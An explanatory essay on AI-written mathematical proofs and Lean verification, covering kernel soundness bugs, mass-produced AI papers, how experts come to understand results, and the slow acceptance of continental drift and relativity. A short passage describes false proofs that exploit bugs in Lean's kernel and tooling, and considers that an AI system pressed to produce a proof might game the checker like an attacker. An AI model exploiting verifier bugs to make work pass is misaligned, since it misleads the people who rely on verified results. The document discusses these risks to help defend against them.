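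The amount of reading depends on how many of the necessary definitions Mathlib already contains. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. The Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them, and argues that the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a working proof would not reveal a definition so broad that it covers groups it shouldn't.

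In the formula H/a, the expert time per check, *a*, now depends on the statement and no longer on the proof. Mathematicians can also check statements in advance, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of formal statements of open conjectures, and experts who vet them now won't have to read them in a hurry later. But most theorems in new papers answer questions that nobody had written down before. Even in Alpöge's release, he wrote the three statements that extend the result to a family of related functions himself, so people had to read them from scratch.

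A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper accompanying it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the two proofs don't correspond. A mismatch wouldn't undermine the theorem, which needs only a valid formal proof of a statement that faithfully expresses it. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it. For about 38 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release, the Lean code didn't even state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did.

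Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from settling what a particular statement means.

Passing a kernel's check also doesn't show that a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will just as readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

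### Can the kernel be wrong?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof.

De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* how the disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so an author could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been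 public for about a week, but Kumar had used an older version that still had it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the kernel bug was reported to them.

Other bugs turned up that summer. Three days before Kumar's disproof, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits then found a fault outside the kernel, in the code Lean uses to split strings of text. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof of that theorem.

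Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies to this kind of worry that the disproof needed two separate bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

They describe different threats. A second kernel is excellent protection against accidental mistakes but much weaker against an attacker. If each of two kernels misses one accidental mistake in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same mistake only once in a million. But someone who knows a bug in each kernel can construct a false proof that passes both every time.

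An AI system under pressure to produce a proof could end up acting like an attacker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI proofs like deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest checks for both. But Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a proof-checking bug unless someone asked it to.

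Breitner's answer was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under his close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do.

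This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce errors. To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler fault that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

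The Riemann proof shows why these layers matter. Sutherland compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling fault, so successful compilation alone would not have ruled out a false proof that exploited the fault. Nanoda is written in Rust and never runs the faulty code, and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean. A false proof would have had to exploit a different weakness in each of these programs to pass them all, including one in a kernel with a proof of soundness.

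### When referees were 99% certain

Referees could not fully check a proof of the Kepler conjecture by reading it. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof that combined about 250 pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. In 2003 the head of the panel reported that the referees were "99% certain" of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

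Being 99% certain is good enough for one theorem but becomes a problem when mathematicians build on many. If a new proof relies on ten earlier results, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

Hales responded by starting a project to write a formal proof, and a team of about twenty people finished it in August 2014 using Isabelle and a similar program, HOL Light. This was sixteen years after the original proof, and people spent more than a decade of that time writing the formal one. The wait for the Riemann hypothesis was a day because Alpöge and Claude had finished their formal proof before they announced the result. The difference doesn't mean that kernels became thousands of times faster.

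Now that AI can write formal proofs, some mathematicians wait for one before announcing a result. Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). When mathematicians can verify their proofs this way, referees largely no longer have to check them for correctness.

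### Is a proof that nobody can read still a proof?

Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, showing that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations, and a computer spent over a thousand hours checking them.

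In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem but argued that its computer-assisted proof changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the proof. Mathematicians believed that part because they trusted a machine to have run correctly, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. So either the theorem had not been proved in the old sense, or a proof could now include something like an experiment.

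Tymoczko pressed the point with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, a genius called Simon, produces such good results that the others begin to accept any claim he says he has verified. Eventually they write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer is any different.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people recognise a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. He added that computers give mathematicians a new way to recognise proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that there was nothing new to explain, because a mathematician who multiplies two long numbers by hand already relies on the empirical belief that no digit was miscopied.

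Detlefsen and Luker are right about long calculations, and their point also applies to referees, since the 99% for Hales's proof was a judgement about how reliable twelve people had been. But Tymoczko had a better case against Appel and Haken's proof than he would have against a formal one. Their program did one specialised job, so a sceptic had to examine that program itself. The formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which Wang (2026) dates to 2005 in *Programs and Proofs*, relies only on a general-purpose kernel that people have tested on many other theorems.

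Anyone can also read a kernel's code, write another kernel and run both on the same proof, whereas the Martians can't look inside Simon's head or get a second opinion from someone who works the same way. Sutherland and Rubinstein each ran the Riemann proof through Lean's own kernel and at least one independent kernel. Their grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis are still partly empirical, because they depend on computers having worked properly. But those grounds are stronger than a panel of referees could offer for a proof of that length.

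What a kernel can't supply is the other thing mathematicians got from surveying a proof, an understanding of why the theorem is true.

### Software, algorithms and the heart pill

The same method works for computer programs, because a program is defined as exactly as a polynomial. In his March 2026 lecture *Lean*, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in the Lean language and proved the new version correct. The proof covers every input, including those that testing would miss.

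A later search still found two bugs. According to a reader's comment on *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), both lay outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a requirement that ruled it out. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The first bug is another example of the problem of the faithful statement, which is often harder for software than for mathematics because a program's users may never have written down everything they expect of it. Number theorists, by contrast, have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means.

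Claims about algorithms suit formal proof equally well. Lean can check a proof that a route-finding method always returns the shortest route, or that it never needs more than a certain number of steps. Researchers still have to measure how many seconds the method takes on a particular phone.

Most scientific claims are of that second kind, although they usually contain some deduction. In the heart pill trial, a kernel could verify the formula that calls for 3,200 patients in each group, and a proof could show that the analysis program computes what the trial plan specifies. Neither could show that the patients swallowed the pills or that the clinics recorded every heart attack. Similarly, in physics, OpenAI's theorem establishes that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, but only measurements can show how closely real water follows those equations.

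## How fast experts can understand new results

A person can know that a theorem is true without understanding it. Adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The proof checker Lean can check a proof of this, and anyone who trusts Lean then knows it is true. Someone who understands the theorem can also explain why it is true. Five dots fit around two sides of a two-by-two square to make a three-by-three square, seven more make a four-by-four square, and each border needs two more dots than the last. She can adapt the argument to cubes, where the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots and the totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64. She can also see why the pattern fails if the sum starts from 3. The corner dot is missing, so 3 + 5 + 7 is 15, one short of a square.

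Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, adapt the argument to new cases and tell where it stops working. Verification requires none of this. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check, but checking it doesn't show how to find another.

### The field that Thurston emptied

The mathematician William Thurston built his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* around the question of how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He thought mathematicians were unhappy with the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they still didn't know why four colours were enough, and that doubts about whether the theorem was true played little part in the dispute.

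Thurston had also seen mathematicians leave a field when new theorems came faster than they could understand them. In the 1970s he proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they had heard he was "cleaning it out", though he believed plenty of interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and partly his own mistaken idea of what his colleagues wanted. He wrote that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding."

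When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into lectures, notes and conversations. He published fewer theorems of his own, but many others joined the field and proved theorems in it.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on open problems across most of mathematics. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures for the release as it stood four days later:

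| | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Presented as complete solutions | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Presented as solutions of special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts posted on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October | 3 |
| Other manuscripts repaired | 14 |

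OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts and still stood behind 719 after withdrawing three because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In November, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* put the share with formal proofs at about a third. That figure may exclude the 38 or so theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. Excluding them would lower the share from 42% to 32%. Leech and colleagues add that, by 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

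### How long the papers take to read

In his first response, published in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton names three solved problems that he cares about and says there are at least ten more. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that some long technical papers take years to review. A senior colleague of hers tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

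In a single night, Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two very different problems both used a trick from his own research: replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Recognising a trick is only part of understanding a proof, but a reader who already knows the main idea has much less to learn. The time it takes to understand a proof therefore depends on the reader as well as on the proof's length and clarity.

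If a suitable specialist needs two weeks to understand one manuscript, all 719 would take nearly 28 years of one person's time, or about a week and a half each for a thousand mathematicians. But mathematicians can't share the work evenly, because a number theorist can't easily read a paper on infinite groups. Wilton's thirteen problems would take him half a year even if each had only one manuscript. The field would also need several people to understand each proof before they could teach it or find new uses for it.

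The form of the release made the results harder to understand. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while a reader may need hours or days to extract it from the paper. The October papers have no named human authors to talk to, and mathematicians didn't have access to the model that wrote them. When Lee asked a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results, its reply called the result "a serious hallucination". OpenAI published summaries of the original model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, readers can't see which approaches the model tried and abandoned, which would help them learn where an argument stops working.

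Even so, people began to build on some results quickly. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part ½, but before October mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region between 0 and 1. The proof runs to 199 pages, yet on 10 October Leech and colleagues could already point to a follow-up paper. Six weeks later Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis. An expert who spent two months studying the 7/8 theorem would have seen a stronger one replace it before finishing, although the method behind the 7/8 proof might still be worth learning. According to Leech and colleagues, it includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and makes two existing methods compatible.

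The release also included a faster method for multiplying large matrices. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since re-proved the result. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

### What a solved problem is worth

Less than four weeks before the release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years turning into talks, simpler proofs and eventually a textbook. Solved problems were therefore a fair measure of progress in understanding, but a company that pursues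 solutions for their own sake can produce them without that later work. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

The October release supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Sauer called the two solutions that used his trick "deeply creative", so a problem solved by an AI system can still be a sign of interesting ideas. But too few people had the time to extract those ideas from the release.

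The medallists also point out that problems train students. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of eleven. He began with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between them (7, 19, 37 and 61), then the differences between those (12, 18 and 24), and saw that the next differences are always 6. He failed to prove the theorem but found a general rule about powers. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A student can evidently still learn from a solved problem if she doesn't look up the answer, but she can't get the credit for solving it first. Henry Bradford, another mathematician who responded to the release, worries that talented young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

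Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists more directly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so a machine-made proof that a computer has verified gives them more to build on. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians relied on for decades and which the *Quanta* column describes as tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. When Axiom formalised the proof in November, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

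That is good evidence that people can use a theorem safely before anyone understands all of it. But different people had understood different parts of the classification, and a reader with a question could ask one of them. It is possible that nobody yet understands any large part of a proof that an AI system wrote last week.

Nguyen's argument also works better for some uses of a theorem than others. A mathematician who needs only the conclusion can cite it. The 7/8 theorem, for instance, guarantees the answers of certain tests for prime numbers, whoever runs them. Someone who wants to solve a related problem that the theorem doesn't cover needs the proof, because a list of true statements gives her nothing to adapt. An AI system could adapt the proof for her, but then her field would depend on that system for its next step too.

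Levent Doğan, who wrote the second response, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but asks why universities have spent decades rewarding people for publishing results. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis traces the low status of exposition at least as far back as the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds". If Doğan and Bessis are right, the shortage of understanding is partly due to what universities choose to reward. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences for explaining AI proofs, and universities could hire and promote people for doing so, though those people would still have to learn the subject first.

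### Longer training and crowded fields

The economist Benjamin Jones measured how that learning has grown in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Using American patents, he found that inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Average team size grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute something new, so people train for longer, specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the rest.

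Patents are an indirect measure of science, and larger research budgets or other changes could also have made teams bigger. But if Jones is right, narrower training leaves fewer people able to understand any given result. That would reduce the available expert hours (H in the formula H/a) even as the total number of scientists grows.

AI explanations could ease this burden. A geometer who needs one idea from number theory could ask a model to teach her that idea instead of taking a course. Jones's data come from long before such tools, so they can't show how much time this saves. But AI discoveries could add to the burden if the next generation has to learn hundreds of new theorems before it can do original research.

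Even people with the right training can't read everything. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) and found that as a field publishes more papers a year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. The most-cited 0.1% of papers in electrical engineering received 1.5% of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly in large fields, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

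Chu and Evans think overloaded readers fall back on papers that everyone already knows, so new ideas seldom get enough attention at once to catch on. Their data show a correlation, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone read the paper, let alone understood it. But the explanation is plausible. Someone who reads 200 papers a year reads 2% of a field that publishes 10,000 and only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000, so two colleagues in the larger field will have read few of the same recent papers.

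If AI summaries let her cover ten times as many papers, she would be back at 2%. This would help her find work she had missed, but she and her colleagues might still pick different papers. A new idea needs many people to examine it together before it can replace an established one, and faster reading doesn't guarantee that.

### When an explanation only feels like understanding

Faster reading also helps less if readers overestimate what they have learned, as the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). A scientist who gets a fluent answer from an AI system may believe she can explain something that she can't explain without it. She may also consider only the hypotheses that AI tools can test and think she has considered every promising one. Or she may forget that the tools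 reflect their builders' choices. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less. They based their argument on earlier psychology research and did not test scientists who used AI.

Later studies support parts of the argument. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. They did 17% worse in an exam without the chatbot, but didn't think they had learned less. Students who used a second version, which gave hints instead of answers, did far better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

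In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues found similar overconfidence in adults. People who used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems scored about three points higher than a comparison group without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Much of the AI-assisted research used older machine-learning methods, so the result may not apply to systems that can choose problems in any field.

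AI can also teach well. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from an AI tutor, in less time, than from a well-taught class. But the instructors had written the tutor's lessons around problems they understood and had given it worked solutions. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a proof that no person has understood, or tell whether the AI's explanation leaves out the difficult part.

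The teaching and reasoning experiments all used material that somebody already understood. To measure how fast experts understand new results, researchers could give mathematicians an October manuscript, with an AI explanation for half of them, and then test everyone without AI. They could ask each person to extend the proof to a case it doesn't cover, or to find the step that fails when one assumption changes. The hours each group needed to pass would show how much AI explanation speeds up understanding. Among people who felt sure they understood the proof, the share who failed would show how often that feeling is wrong.

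## How long continental drift, relativity and Helicobacter pylori took to be accepted

Experts can understand a new idea and still reject it. Geologists in the 1920s understood Alfred Wegener's claim that continents move, but most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. The *reception lag* is the time between an idea's first publication and its general acceptance by the relevant experts. It was about 56 years for continental drift and about eleven years for the finding that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers. For relativity, it ranged from about five years to more than forty, depending on the country and the theory (special or general).

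Better instruments and faster experiments could have shortened the lag if scientists spent most of those years collecting evidence, but would have helped much less if scientists spent most of that time arguing over evidence they already had.

### Continental drift, 1912 to about 1968

Wegener, a German meteorologist, published his theory of continental drift in 1912 and expanded it into a book in 1915. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes the puzzle he was trying to solve. Fossils in Africa, India and South America were so alike that animals and plants must once have been able to spread between them. Many geologists supposed that the land in between had later sunk and become ocean floor. But gravity surveys had shown that continents float on denser rock, much as ice floats on water (isostasy), so a continent couldn't sink to the bottom of the sea. Wegener agreed that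 the continents had once been connected, but proposed that they had moved apart, leaving oceans between them.

Wegener's best evidence came from ancient climates. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left traces over almost half the Earth, including the hottest deserts. When he put the southern continents back together, the traces clustered around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this impressed even his critics.

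Geologists also needed a new explanation of how mountains form, because their usual one had just failed. They had thought the Earth shrank as it cooled and wrinkled like a drying apple. By the early twentieth century they knew that the folds in the Alps would have required an impossible amount of shrinking, and that radioactive rocks keep supplying the Earth with new heat.

Wegener lacked a convincing force to move the continents. In the 1920s Reginald Daly, a Harvard geologist, suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought radioactive heat melts the rock beneath them from time to time. In Britain, Arthur Holmes proposed in 1927 that this heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust, as a stove does in a pan of soup. Hot rock rises under the ridges in the middle of the oceans, carries the continents sideways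 and sinks again at the deep trenches. Geologists now accept that mantle currents move the continents.

Critics objected that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid when shaken quickly and still flow under steady pressure. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer but spreads out if left alone for years. Scandinavia provided some evidence that rock behaves this way too. The land there has been rising since the ice sheets weighing it down melted, so the material underneath must be able to flow. But this showed only vertical movement, and Wegener's theory required continents to move thousands of kilometres sideways.

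### Was the missing mechanism to blame?

The usual explanation for the long delay in accepting continental drift is that Wegener had no plausible mechanism, and *The Anna Karenina principle* (Bornmann and Marx, 2011) repeats it. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) argues instead that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with how they thought geology should be done.

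Part of that conflict was about method. American geologists believed in weighing several explanations against the observations, but Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support.

Drift also conflicted with a model that already made accurate predictions. Geologists had two explanations for why mountains float so high. George Airy had proposed that the crust is thicker under mountains, and John Henry Pratt that it is less dense there. John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's version did not allow, so American geologists kept Pratt's version and rejected drift.

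Their third objection was that if continents had moved and changed the climate as they went, many inferences about the past would be unsafe. Geologists routinely used present conditions to interpret old rocks, so they took tropical fossils to mean a tropical climate.

Historians often date the American rejection to a symposium that petroleum geologists held in New York in 1926. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively by then. It also denies that the papers against Wegener justified rejecting every kind of continental movement. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the fossils without drift by proposing that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later sunk. Their only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were trying to explain, but the idea was popular. Alexander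 du Toit, a South African geologist, published a detailed synthesis of the evidence for drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America. Willis was still calling the theory a fairytale in 1944 (quoted in O'Hara, *Continental Drift*, 2018).

Oreskes has good evidence that the lack of a mechanism was not the whole reason geologists resisted continental drift. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift, yet American opposition did not soften. Europeans, who had the same mechanisms to consider, were more receptive.

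But Holmes could not test the mechanism he proposed. Nobody in the 1930s could detect currents in the mantle, and geologists knew very little about the deep ocean floor. Frankel (2012), in *The continental drift controversy*, dates the dispute over mechanism from 1921 to 1951, so it did not end when Holmes published. Pellegrini (2019) quotes other scholars who blame the delay partly on the difficulty of testing drift rigorously with the techniques of the time. It seems likely that geologists everywhere lacked a decisive test, and that many Americans were also unwilling to take the theory seriously without one.

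### How the sea floor settled the question

The first new evidence came in the 1950s from the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, which is level at the equator and steeper towards the poles. The angle at which the field slopes depends on latitude:

tan(slope) = 2 × tan(latitude)

Lava that cools at a latitude of 30° records a magnetic slope of about 49°. If geologists find that slope in an old lava flow now on the equator, either the rock has travelled about 3,300 kilometres or the magnetic pole has moved.

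British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found many such mismatches. At first geophysicists preferred to think that the poles had moved. But if only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age would indicate the same pole position on every continent. By the late 1950s, comparisons with rocks from India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved too. Sceptics could still object, as Bornmann and Marx point out, that chemical changes might have altered the rocks' magnetism long after they formed.

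The decisive data came from ship surveys of the sea floor, which the US Navy had paid for since the Second World War for military reasons. In 1958 and 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff described magnetic stripes on the floor of the Pacific, but neither they nor their colleagues could explain them. At about the same time the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea, proposing that new sea floor forms at the ridges and moves away on both sides.

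In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined this with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently. If new rock records the field as it cools and then moves away, the sea floor should have stripes of alternating magnetism, with the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so if each side moves 2.5 centimetres a year, the first boundary between stripes should lie about 20 kilometres from the ridge.

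Researchers had confirmed Vine and Matthews's hypothesis by 1966, only three years after its publication, because much of the data already existed. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the movements could be described as those of rigid plates on a sphere, whose edges matched the known earthquake zones. By the early 1970s, plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

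Oreskes adds that geologists had by then loosened or dropped the commitments that had made drift unacceptable. This may have helped, but it's hard to say how much because the sea-floor data arrived in the same period. American geologists in 1930 might have changed their minds just as quickly if they had seen the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

### Special relativity was popular before its strongest tests

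In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. This means that time and distance depend on the observer.

Most physicists then believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found nothing. Hendrik Lorentz had explained their failure by assuming that objects shrink as they move through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first fitted the known data about equally well.

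Measuring fast electrons didn't help to choose between the two theories, because both predict that an electron's mass grows by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, an electron should be 25% heavier than at rest. Walter Kaufmann's early experiments seemed to contradict both theories and to support a third, by Max Abraham.

German physicists nevertheless adopted Einstein's theory within a few years. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush, 1999) reviews the historical research on their reasons. Max Planck, one of Germany's leading physicists, was attracted to the theory because its laws hold for every observer. He presented it in Berlin in the winter of 1905–06 and argued that Kaufmann's data did not rule it out. He encouraged his students to work on it and, as an editor of *Annalen der Physik*, made sure the journal published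 competent papers on it. Other physicists took it up because it offered a new way to work on electrons.

By 1911 Arnold Sommerfeld considered relativity so well established that he changed the subject of his talk at a major conference to something more controversial. That year Max Laue published the first authoritative textbook on relativity and conceded in it that the theory's experimental basis was inadequate.

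Physicists elsewhere knew of much the same experiments but responded very differently:

| Country | Reception of special relativity |
|---|---|
| Germany | Many physicists accepted it by 1910 |
| Russia | Physicists took an early interest, partly because they respected German physics |
| United States | Two physical chemists introduced it in 1909 and stressed its experimental support |
| Britain | Ebenezer Cunningham introduced it in 1907 but thought it compatible with an ether, which most British physicists kept for years |
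| France | Most physicists ignored or rejected it until the 1950s |

The evidence for relativity differed little from place to place, so training and local leadership probably explain much of the variation in its acceptance. Physicists at Cambridge already had their own theory of electrons and the ether, and treated Einstein's work as a minor comment on it. Paul Langevin was an able advocate of relativity in France, but he taught a small elite group.

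Younger scientists were also more likely to support relativity. Frank Sulloway found a correlation of −0.47 between age and support among 308 scientists whose views on the theory before 1930 are known.

Historians know less about individual scientists' reasons. Brush tabulated studies from nine countries covering 137 supporters of relativity and 54 opponents, but these studies gave reasons for only 26 of the supporters. Seven were drawn to the mathematics, six wanted a more unified physics and six cited the Michelson–Morley experiment. The sample is too small to rank the reasons, but it fits Brush's view that many physicists accepted relativity for its elegance and coherence as well as the evidence.

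In the 1930s, physicists ran stronger tests and confirmed that mass can turn into energy and that moving clocks run slow, which Lorentz's contraction alone could not explain. By then special relativity was also part of quantum mechanics. According to the historian Andrew Warwick, whom Brush cites, anyone who worked on atoms or radiation in the mid-1930s needed a practical knowledge of it.

### General relativity became famous long before it was useful

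In 1915 Einstein extended relativity to gravity, which he explained as a curvature of space and time. The predictions of general relativity differed from those of Newton's theory in three ways that astronomers could hope to measure.

Astronomers already had data to test one prediction of general relativity. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and they had known since 1859 that it shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory correctly accounted for the excess, which is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

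The second difference was that the Sun should bend passing starlight by an angle of 4GM/(c²R), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The angle is 1.75 arcseconds, about the width of a small coin seen from two kilometres away. A calculation based on Newton's theory gives half as much. Einstein also predicted that light loses energy as it moves away from a massive body, which makes it slightly redder.

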